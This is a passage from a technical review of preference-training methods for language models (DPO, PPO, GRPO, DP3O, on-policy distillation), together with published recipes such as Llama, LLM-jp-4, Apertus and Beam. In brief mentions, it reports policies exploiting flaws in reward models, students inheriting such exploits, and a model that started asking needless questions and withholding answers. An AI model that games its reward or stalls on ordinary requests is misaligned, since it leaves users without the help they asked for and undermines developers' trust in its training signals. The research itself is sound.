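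In the dialogue experiment, Llama-2-7B was trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, and its responses were scored by a reward model not used in training. The SFT model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so iterative DPO closed just over 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to DPO's by 42% to 30%, and to iterative DPO's by 36% to 28%. The rest were ties.

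The safety results depended heavily on the data. Starting from an SFT model that had never seen the safety dataset, DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time, while PPO reached 99.5%. DPO improved with further SFT on the dataset's safe answers and with careful filtering of the response pairs. One filter produced a model that was fairly helpful but only 80.8% safe, and another produced one that was 95.8% safe but less helpful than the SFT model it started from. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised the safety rate to 99.9% but left helpfulness almost as low. Only PPO did well on both safety and helpfulness without filtering.

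The largest differences came from programming contests, where the reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. These are the results for Code Llama 34B:

| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

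On APPS, a model got five attempts at each problem. On CodeContests, it wrote 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on the public tests and submitted ten. PPO scored 22.4%, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, a larger model that DeepMind had built for such contests. The DPO model, which scored 0%, had started writing meaningless fragments of code. PPO's advantage depended on model size, since at 7 billion parameters it did slightly worse than SFT on APPS.

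The reward in these runs was nearly perfect, so they provide little evidence about learned reward models. They also favour PPO in one respect, because on many problems iterative DPO had to train on an off-policy winner paired with an on-policy loser. Each pair needs a winning program, and when all five of the model's samples failed, the winner came from the dataset's own solutions.

PPO needed careful tuning to outperform simpler methods. With a batch size of 64 and no extra techniques, it solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half of the SFT model's rate. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, a larger batch to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one to 44.4%. On dialogue, the same three changes raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718. Testing only the untuned version on code would have suggested that PPO makes the model worse,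 which is a good reason to distrust any comparison in which one method was tuned more than the other.

Ivison and colleagues (2024) reached a milder conclusion after starting with a strong open SFT model and changing the preference data, the algorithm and other components in turn. PPO beat DPO across a range of datasets, but better preference data helped more than switching from DPO to PPO.

### Fresh samples and the reward model

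*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the reference policy, so that neither could do better merely by moving further from it. The online methods performed clearly better. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain the gap on its own. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which response in a pair was preferred, but worse at writing responses.

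Moving from offline to online training usually adds a reward model as well as fresh samples. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried to separate the two by giving offline DPO a reward model and no new samples. They call this method DP3O. It first trains a reward model on the labelled pairs and has it estimate the probability $\hat p$ that each winner really is better. It then mixes this estimate with the original label to get a target $t$:

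$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p, \qquad \text{loss} = -t \log \sigma(z) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-z)$$

Here $z$ is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, as in DPO, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the original label. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss is ordinary DPO, which keeps falling as $z$ grows. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\hat p = 0.7$, the loss is lowest when $z = \log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, and rises again when $z$ exceeds that value.

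Zhang and colleagues tested the method with Pythia-2.8B on 4,700 prompts from the Anthropic dialogues. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for people, both to label the pairs and to judge the results. Iterative DPO went through three rounds, with eight samples per prompt and a third of the prompts in each. The win rates are averages over comparisons with the SFT model's answers and with the dataset's preferred answers. In two further tests, the team flipped some of the labels at random:

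| Method | Original labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.9 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.6 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.7 hours |

With the original labels, adding the reward model recovered half of the 9.4-point gap. Recovering the other half required something only iterative DPO had, such as fresh samples or the wider difference between the best and worst of eight responses. These figures support the paper's description of the explicit reward model as a key factor. The paper also describes DP3O's performance as comparable to iterative DPO's, which somewhat overstates it.

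The reward model probably contributed to DP3O's gain. Softer labels alone might have helped, because they remove DPO's incentive to keep widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses, but softening every label by the same fixed amount made the policy worse than ordinary DPO. Taking the label probabilities from a DPO-trained policy instead of a reward model also gave a worse result than DP3O.

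The reward model may help because it is less able to memorise mistakes. When the team flipped labels at random, a policy could memorise every label, while a reward model built on the same network stayed at chance. This fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation for the 10-to-12-point lead of their online DPO, which is that judging is easier to learn than generating. But the experiment suits the reward model unusually well. The gold judge was also a language model with a single output and followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so the reward model had exactly the right form to imitate it.

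Fresh samples can do harm when many preference labels are wrong. With 45% of labels flipped, each round of iterative DPO made the policy worse, and by the end its answers beat the SFT model's only 17% of the time. Training amplifies a bad judge's errors when the judge picks the best and worst of eight new responses, whereas the damage is limited if it can only relabel existing pairs. A 45% flip rate is extreme, but even at 30%, DP3O did better than iterative DPO.

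The gains were smaller on ordinary benchmarks. With UltraFeedback as training data, DP3O's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6% for Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and 19.3% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.2%. The DPO figures come from an earlier paper, so small differences in set-up could account for part of the gap.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OffSeeker* that research agents, which are language models that answer a question by searching the web in many steps, don't need fresh samples. In theory, fresh samples should matter most on long tasks like these, where a fixed dataset covers few of the paths a policy might take. But they are expensive to collect because every search costs money. In a trial run, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

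An 8-billion-parameter agent was trained entirely offline, with SFT on 33,000 example searches and then DPO on 21,000 pairs. It beat WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, on three of six benchmarks and lost on the other three. The two agents learned from different data, so the result is better evidence of the value of good training examples than of how the algorithms compare. DPO added only about 2 points on average to the scores after SFT.

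Zhou and colleagues also list results for other agents before and after online reinforcement learning. DeepDive-9B hardly improved. WebSailor-v2, with 30 billion parameters, gained about 10 points on average across four benchmarks, including a rise from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts. Offline training can evidently produce a competitive small agent, but these figures are no reason to think a larger agent could skip online training without loss.

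### The policy-gradient update

Policy-gradient methods and DPO look very different on paper. Applied to the same two fresh samples, they do nearly the same thing. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward minus a baseline. With two responses, each can serve as the other's baseline, and the step is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_1 - r_2)\;\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

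where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards. If $y_1$ is the better response, the DPO step is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-z)\;\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

The direction is identical and only the weight in front differs. REINFORCE pushes harder when the reward gap is large. DPO ignores the size of the reward gap and pushes less as the policy learns to separate the two responses. (A KL penalty would be subtracted from the rewards in REINFORCE, while DPO has one built into $z$.)

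REINFORCE and DPO differ more as the number of responses sampled per prompt grows. REINFORCE trains on every response in the group, whereas DPO usually uses only the best and the worst. If all the responses fail a test, REINFORCE makes no update, while DPO has to skip the prompt or use a preferred response from another source.

Xu and colleagues' comparison of iterative DPO and PPO comes closest to testing the effect of the update method. On dialogue, PPO led by 0.04 on the reward scale and by 8 percentage points in GPT-4 evaluations. On code, its lead was much larger, but the two methods also differed in how often they took new samples, where the winning programs came from and how much tuning they received. Swamy and colleagues got the benefits of online training with a DPO loss and no policy gradient.

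There is little evidence that the policy-gradient update itself is important for open-ended preferences. The case for it is stronger when success is rare and a program checks the answer. A cleaner experiment would apply the policy-gradient update and a simpler one to the same samples and scores at every step, then compare the resulting policies at equal KL divergence.

### PPO without the value network

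PPO uses a value network to reduce noise. Averaging over several responses to the same prompt also reduces it, without a second network to train. *Back to Basics* (2024), by Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, used this simpler approach to argue that PPO is a poor fit for RLHF and that REINFORCE-style methods can match it.

Two such baselines are in common use. Leave-one-out REINFORCE, or RLOO, compares each response with the average of the others. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation. For $k$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the advantages are

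$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four responses have rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, RLOO gives them advantages of 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33, while GRPO gives them 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. RLOO's formula is the numerator of GRPO's multiplied by $k/(k-1)$, so the only real difference is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

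GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update but drops its value network, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. If an answer about careers contains four good ideas and one bad one, PPO's value network can in principle detect that the expected reward fell at the bad one, whereas GRPO raises or lowers the probability of the whole answer.

Hou and colleagues measured how much this costs. They repeated some of their PPO runs with GRPO, using the same SFT model and reward models. These are the averages over the same five benchmarks, which cover maths, coding, science and general knowledge:

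| Reward model | Responses per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 9B | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

PPO and GRPO both improved on the SFT model, and neither was meaningfully better overall. PPO was a little better at coding, and GRPO kept more of the SFT model's general knowledge. The test isolates the effect of the value network fairly well, because the team's PPO also sampled groups of responses and normalised their rewards.

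However, GRPO was less stable. It moved further from the SFT model, and its responses grew longer. To stabilise it, the team multiplied all negative rewards by a constant below 1, which weakened the penalty for poor responses. In these runs, the value network seems to have made training more stable without raising the final score. All five benchmarks have checkable answers, so they would not have revealed a difference in the quality of open-ended writing.

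Clipping matters only if the policy takes several steps on one batch of samples, and Hou and colleagues took eight. On the first step, each token's probability is the same as when it was sampled, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the clip has no effect.

### The OXRL study

Larger studies have since compared many algorithms at once. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), covers 17 algorithms in about 3,500 runs with different tasks, rewards and hyperparameters. But Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, points out that the study used models of only one size, so it couldn't show whether the ranking changes as models grow. *Back-to-Basics Revisited* benchmarks 16 algorithms and tunes them extensively, which helps avoid comparing simpler methods with an untuned PPO.

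Li built OXRL, a framework in which 51 algorithms share the same code except for their loss functions and any extra components they need. The study, a single-author preprint, compared eight of these algorithms on Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters and tested 20 versions of DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It took about 240 training runs and cost roughly $700 in computing time. All the training used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. SFT used the dataset's solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of the models' own attempts.

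None of the variants significantly beat ordinary DPO. This shows that none was dramatically better, but several may still have been somewhat better. The study made 19 comparisons, so it set a strict threshold of $p < 0.0026$ to avoid false positives, and it had only five runs of each variant. DPO's own five runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and a variant that varied as much would have had to beat DPO by about 6 points to meet the threshold. ORPO, which combines SFT with preference training, led by 4.1 points ($p = 0.013$) and missed the threshold, although a gain of that size would matter to most developers.

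The number of independent runs is also in doubt. Li found a bug that fed the model data in the same order regardless of the random seed. Twelve of the variants each ended with the same loss in all five runs, which is hard to reconcile with the spread in their reported accuracy. After fixing the bug, Li repeated the main 1.5-billion-parameter comparison and part of the 3-billion-parameter one, and the methods ranked in the same order.

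Second, the ranking of the methods reversed between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. Most columns use strict marking, which requires the answer in a set format, and the last uses looser marking, which allows the answer anywhere in the response. KTO is a version of DPO that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response, and SGRPO is the study's main version of GRPO.

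| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, looser marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

SimPO goes from last place to first, and SFT from first to last, but much of the reversal comes from answer format. Under looser marking, SimPO drops to fourth of the five methods at 7 billion parameters and DPO leads. Even under strict marking, SimPO leads DPO by 26 problems out of 1,319, about what chance could produce.

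Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 62.9% of problems under the looser rule, against 10.7% under the strict one. SFT lowered the looser score to 44.3%, DPO to 42.9% and SimPO to 40.6%. On this measure, all three methods made the model worse at maths, and the strict scores mostly reflect how well it learned to present an answer. Li's estimate that model size is worth about 50 points, far more than any choice of algorithm, therefore depends heavily on how the untrained models formatted their answers.

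SFT beat every version of DPO in the main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters but came last at 7 billion, and this drop holds under both marking rules. One explanation is that the larger model already solved three quarters of the problems, so it had little to learn from imitating the dataset's solutions and more from comparing its own. Another is that the 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, but Li lacked the resources to train the whole 7-billion-parameter model to check.

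SimPO's poor scores on small models may also come from its settings. Its loss looks at the average log-probability per token and asks the winner to exceed the loser by a margin:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. With the study's $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a pair meets the margin only when the averages differ by 5, which means that the winner's tokens are typically about 150 times as likely as the loser's. Two plausible solutions to the same maths problem will almost never differ by that much. The study didn't tune each variant, so it can't distinguish a bad loss function from a bad setting. The choice of pairs could change the ranking too, as Melikidze and colleagues found when they replaced DPO with SimPO.

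SGRPO, the main online method, scored highest at 1.5 billion parameters, 8.9 points above DPO and 3.6 above SFT, but it used about eight times as much compute as DPO. It has no results at 3 or 7 billion, so the reversal isn't evidence for or against reinforcement learning. Li takes SGRPO's lead as partly contradicting Wu and colleagues (2025), who argued that GRPO and DPO are equivalent in theory. But SGRPO kept generating new solutions while DPO reused old pairs, so fresh samples could explain the lead even if the two updates are equivalent when applied to the same samples. One of the 20 variants, called "online DPO", could have tested this, but its runs were as short as the others and used a single processor, so there is little sign that it generated new samples.

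Two other versions of GRPO did far worse than SGRPO. GSPO, which calculates one probability ratio for a whole response instead of one per token, reached 39.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, and CISPO, which clips the ratios differently, reached 5.2%. Both figures come from a checkpoint a third of the way through training. The CISPO run was clipping 73% to 85% of its ratios and its KL divergence had become undefined, so it had probably broken down. Like the untuned PPO on APPS, this run shows that an online method's score can depend heavily on details unrelated to its main idea.

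All these differences shrank outside the training task. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the five methods that Li tested at 1.5 billion parameters finished within 0.54 points of one another, less than the sampling error on 5,000 questions. Their averages on three tests of general reasoning were within 0.47 points. For these models, the choice of algorithm mainly affected performance on GSM8K problems in the GSM8K format.

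## What developers' published recipes show

A technical report on a released model shows that its team's choices worked well enough for release, often at a scale few researchers could afford to repeat. Teams publish comparisons for only a few of their choices, so a report rarely shows that the alternatives were worse.

### From one reward model to many specialists

The early recipes were variations on InstructGPT's three stages. For Llama 2 (July 2023), Meta still had people compare responses and trained reward models on their choices, but it added a simpler step, rejection sampling, before PPO. In this step, the model generates several responses to a prompt and is trained to imitate the one the reward model scores highest. A year later, Meta left PPO out of Llama 3 and alternated SFT and DPO over several rounds. Tulu 3 used DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable rewards.

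DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) made that last step the main one. According to *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), DeepSeek first ran GRPO on a pretrained model, with no SFT, and used the result to seed reasoning behaviour. The main run then went through SFT, reinforcement learning on reasoning, SFT on the best samples and a final round of reinforcement learning.

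Two other recipes from 2025 dealt differently with requests that no program can check. Moonshot AI had its Kimi K2 model compare pairs of its own responses against written rubrics. To keep these judgments reliable, the company also trained the model as a judge on tasks with verifiable answers. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI used Geng and colleagues' delta-learning rule, mostly pairing preferred responses from a large Qwen model with rejected responses from a tiny one. Melikidze and colleagues found that such pairs make a poor reward model, but the institute trained the policy on them directly.

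According to Lambert, by 2026 developers had moved to training many specialist models and merging them into one. He credits Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash with introducing the merging method, which the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls multi-teacher on-policy distillation. He names DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models as later models trained with it.

Three reports from the autumn of 2026 describe their models' preference training in detail. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) presents an open Japanese model, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) presents an open Swiss one from ETH Zurich and EPFL. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers Reflection AI's first open-weight model.

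| Model | Date | Prompts | Origin of the pairs | Reward signal | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | Labellers and customers | Own samples, ranked by people | Reward model | PPO |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Annotators | Own models' samples, compared by people | Reward models for helpfulness and safety | Rejection sampling, then PPO |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Annotators and models | Own models' samples, compared and sometimes edited by people | Preference labels, plus a reward model to pick SFT data | Rounds of SFT and DPO |
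| Tulu 3 | November 2024 | Public datasets, user logs and models | Many models, including its own, judged by GPT-4o | Preference labels, then program checks | DPO, then PPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Checkable problems and general requests | Used only for reward models | Program checks, plus reward models for general requests | GRPO |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Checkable and open-ended tasks | Own samples, compared by the model itself | Program checks and self-judged rubrics | Reinforcement learning |
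| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | Public mixture | Large model's answers over a small model's | Preference labels, then mostly program checks | DPO, then a version of GRPO |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | Sorted by domain | None in the merging stage | Domain rewards, then teachers' probabilities | Reinforcement learning, then distillation |
| LLM-jp-4 | October 2026 | Mostly reused from SFT | Best and worst of 4 own samples | Judge model's scores | DPO |
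| Apertus 1.5, 8B | October 2026 | Reused from Olmo 3's preference data | Best and worst of 12 own samples | Program checks, then a judge model | Reinforcement learning, online DPO, then self-distillation |
| Beam | November 2026 | Public prompts, user logs and models | Own response against a fixed one from another model | Program checks, rubrics and a generative reward model | GRPO for two teachers, then distillation |

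People compared the responses in the first three recipes, but models did most of the comparing after that. PPO disappears from the table after 2024. This fits Hou and colleagues' finding that GRPO reaches about the same scores without a value network, but teams may also have copied a method they had seen succeed in DeepSeek-R1.

### Best against worst of four

LLM-jp-4 has the simplest recent recipe in the table. Liu and colleagues ran SFT and then DPO, with no reinforcement learning. They drew prompts at random from the SFT data and added one set of safety prompts. For each prompt, they sampled four responses from the SFT model at a temperature of 1.0 and used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to score each for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They then paired the highest-scoring response, as the winner, with the lowest-scoring one, as the loser.

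They then applied three filters:

- The winner had to score above 6.
- The two scores had to differ by at least 2.
- Neither final answer could be more than 1.5 times as long as the other, which limits how much the model can learn simply to write more.

For safety prompts, the scale ran from 1 to 5 and the thresholds were looser. Filtering left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

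The first two filters require every pair to have a decent winner and a visible gap, so they address both sides of the dispute over whether a better winner or a wider gap matters more. The $\beta$ of 0.5 is five times the value in many of the DPO experiments, so the incentive to keep separating the two responses fades when the difference between their log-ratios is a fifth as large.

Liu and colleagues trained LLM-jp-4 without reinforcement learning, but they didn't compare their recipe with one that included it, so their results don't show that a modern reasoning model can do without it. They also used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, to generate the reasoning and most of the answers in their SFT data. LLM-jp-4 therefore gained some of the benefit of reinforcement learning by imitating that model's outputs.

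The choice of judge also had a legal basis. The team builds training data only with models that have open-source licences. The terms of Claude, Llama and the GPT models available only through OpenAI's service rule them out. The use of gpt-oss-120b therefore shows that it was permitted and good enough, but not that it was the best judge available.

### Preference training before or after verifiable rewards

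Developers order the stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026), which examined checkpoints from several open models, lists SFT, DPO and then verifiable rewards for OLMo 2. For the smaller Apertus model, it lists SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage.

The Apertus team had a practical reason to run preference training after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning alone, the 70-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 253 tokens and its AlpacaEval score was 25.9. Preference training raised these figures to 495 tokens and 59.4, while scores for following precise instructions changed by no more than a point. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may come from length, since judge models tend to favour longer answers. But the share of degenerate outputs also fell, from 10.6% to 3.3%.

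Both forms of DPO in this recipe use Olmo 3's preference prompts without the original responses or labels. For offline DPO, 24 models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters answered each prompt. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the answers for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following, and the team paired the best with the worst. For online DPO, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the policy's new responses for helpfulness alone, and the best and worst again formed the pair.

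The report includes an ablation, which is a test that adds or removes one part of a recipe. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model, Xu and colleagues tried several ways to continue and measured two benchmarks of precise instruction-following:

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 85.8 | 83.0 |
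| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO with a judge model did as well on IFEval as reinforcement learning with programs that check each constraint, and came within two points of it on Multi-IF. This is surprising because the programs check exactly what the benchmark measures, while the judge model rated only helpfulness. Combining the two methods worked best.

This is some of the best evidence in any recipe on whether PPO-style training is needed, though it has limits. The reinforcement learning run covered maths, code, vision and other tasks, and only 80,000 of its 349,300 prompts concerned instruction-following. The team saw no plateau in its scores, so a longer run might have pulled ahead. The gap between online and offline DPO is consistent with a benefit from fresh samples, but the two also had different judges and settings. Offline pairs of this kind may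 suit IFEval badly, as they did in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment.

The result didn't carry over to the larger model, either. Online DPO on its own made the 70-billion-parameter Apertus give short, brittle answers, so the team ran offline DPO first. The report lists a $\beta$ of 25 for the offline stage, 50 times LLM-jp-4's 0.5, but the two values aren't directly comparable because Apertus's offline version averages the log-probabilities over the length of the response instead of adding them up. For a 250-token answer, 25 times the average equals 0.1 times the sum, so Apertus's effective $\beta$ is a fifth of LLM-jp-4's.

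### How on-policy distillation merges specialists

In the older recipes, one model went through every stage in turn, and each stage could damage what an earlier one had taught. The MiMo approach trains separate specialists instead, for example one for coding and one for conversation, and then teaches a single student to behave like each of them in its own area. One step of the merging stage goes as follows:

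1. Take a prompt and choose the teacher responsible for that kind of task.
2. Have the student write a response.
3. Have the teacher read the response and, at every position, give its own probabilities for the next token.
4. Adjust the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.
5. Throw the response away and continue with the updated student.

The teacher writes nothing. It only reads what the student has written, so the student gets guidance in the situations it creates itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. Beam's loss for a response of $T$ tokens is, in essence,

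$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that point. Suppose the student is answering the request for career advice, has written "You could", and only three words can come next:

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Contribution to reverse KL | Contribution to forward KL |
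|---|---|---|---|---|
| volunteer | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| travel | 0.20 | 0.39 | −0.13 | 0.26 |
| quit | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.02 | −0.03 |
| Total | | | 0.80 | 0.34 |

Beam uses the reverse KL divergence, which weights each word by the student's probability. Nearly all the loss comes from "quit", which is likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher. The forward KL divergence weights each word by the teacher's probability, so it most strongly corrects the student's low probability for "travel". *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model trained from four teachers for engineering tasks, uses the forward version on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and treats all other tokens as a single group.

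Distillation compares the student with the teacher at every token, so a 200-token response gives the student 200 comparisons, whereas a reward model gives it one number. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Lu and Thinking Machines that distillation reaches the quality of a policy trained with reinforcement learning using 50 to 100 times less compute. That saving requires a good teacher, which also has to be trained.

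Distillation looks like a departure from RLHF, but the two objectives are closely related. The derivation of DPO showed that the best policy for a reward $r$ is the reference policy multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. Suppose a teacher has reached that optimum. The divergence between student and teacher over whole responses is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

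The expression in brackets is the RLHF objective, and $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the student, so matching the teacher and maximising the teacher's reward have the same solution. The equivalence is only approximate in practice, because real teachers don't reach the optimum and Beam's loss treats the text so far as fixed when it calculates each update. Still, it explains how a final stage with no reward model can pass on behaviour that the teacher learned from one. The student can also inherit the teacher's ways of exploiting flaws in the reward model.

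The MiMo and Beam recipes used reinforcement learning to produce the teachers, so the lack of a reward in the merging stage isn't evidence that reinforcement learning is unnecessary.

### Variations on the merging step

Developers have settled on the general method but not on its details. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes DeepSeek V4 as using more than ten teachers and comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists. Each prompt goes to only one of them, so adding specialists doesn't increase the compute needed to score a batch. The specialists provide the only training signal in Solar's merging stage. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), MiMo-V2.5 adds a reward for the final outcome so that the student can surpass its teachers, and includes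 a frozen copy of the student among the teachers to limit drift.

The teacher seems to need the same starting point as the student. *MOPD* (2026) tested two versions of the loss on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they did about equally well when the teachers shared the student's starting point. The team then replaced the maths teacher with a stronger Qwen model from outside the pipeline, and the student got worse with both versions. With one of them, training collapsed at around step 18, and two benchmark scores fell from 52 and 65 to below 1. Malik and colleagues found a similar but milder effect with reward models, which helped PPO less when they came from a different base model than the policy.

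Beam's report gives scores for both teachers and the merged model. A dash marks a teacher with no role in training that skill:

| Benchmark | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| AIME 2026 (maths) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
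| AA-Omniscience (facts, with wrong answers penalised) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The student roughly matches the better teacher on most tests and outperforms it on some, but the comparison leaves out open-ended conversation, where preference training matters most. The Beam team also found that SFT alone on examples written by both teachers didn't recover the teachers' full performance, which is evidence for distillation in this case.

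It is less clear whether this is the best way to merge models. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that its version recovered 97.0% of the average gain of six specialists, against 79.8% for the strongest earlier method. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that specialists with a common base model may not need this training. It calculates the merged weights layer by layer from a few hundred of the teachers' own answers, and reports a model that is more accurate on average than either teacher. If that holds for the largest models, several companies could have replaced an expensive training stage with a calculation, but their reports don't provide evidence either way.

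### Where the preference data enters

In a pipeline of this kind, preferences shape one of the teachers. Beam has an agentic teacher, which learned coding, maths and tool use from tasks with checkable results, and an alignment teacher, which learned helpfulness, safety, accuracy and instruction-following. In the merging stage, the alignment teacher supervises responses to all conversation and safety prompts, and the agentic teacher supervises responses to all maths and coding prompts. For instruction-following and long documents, each teacher supervises half the responses.

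Every two weeks, Reflection collected human labels on 200 to 300 prompts, with responses from its latest checkpoints and from other companies' models. Five annotators judged each pair, and the team averaged the judgements of the three who agreed most. It used the labels to calibrate two judges, not to train the policy. One judge was for testing, and the other was a generative reward model for GRPO. Human judgements therefore influence the finished model indirectly, through the reward model, then the alignment teacher, then the student.

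Fresh labels mattered because annotators' priorities shifted as the model improved. They cared most about whether a response covered everything in the request when the checkpoints were early and weak, but cared more about focus later. A judge calibrated once on the early labels would have kept rewarding coverage, and rewarding coverage produced bloated answers in the rubric experiments.

For each training prompt, the generative reward model compares Beam's answer with a fixed answer from another model and returns one of five verdicts, from strongly worse to strongly better. Scoring answers one at a time, without a comparison, kept the scores within each group of responses to about a quarter of the available range. Reward variance was therefore low, which Razin and colleagues' theory predicts will slow learning. The fixed answers also had to be hard enough to beat, since otherwise the policy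 started with nearly perfect scores and had little to learn.

Two earlier versions of this recipe had failed. In the first, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model, and in the second, it levelled off too soon. The team switched to stronger judges and better fixed answers, then patched the remaining exploits. In the final run, quality rose throughout. The internal test predicted that Beam would beat GLM-5.2, a rival open model, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%. This is good evidence that over-optimisation hadn't made the judge's preferences diverge from those of the people it imitated, at least on average and against one opponent.

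Mixing tasks caused some problems. Certain tool-use exercises required the model to ask a simulated user for missing details, and it then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations. The team added two penalties, one for unnecessary content and one for withholding an answer, and set their weights by how well each matched human labels.

SFT also did more than prepare the ground. Successive revisions of the SFT data raised the model's expected win rate against GLM-5.2 from about 24% to 37% before any reinforcement learning. The report offers a formula for how far reinforcement learning can then shift a habit such as excessive formatting:

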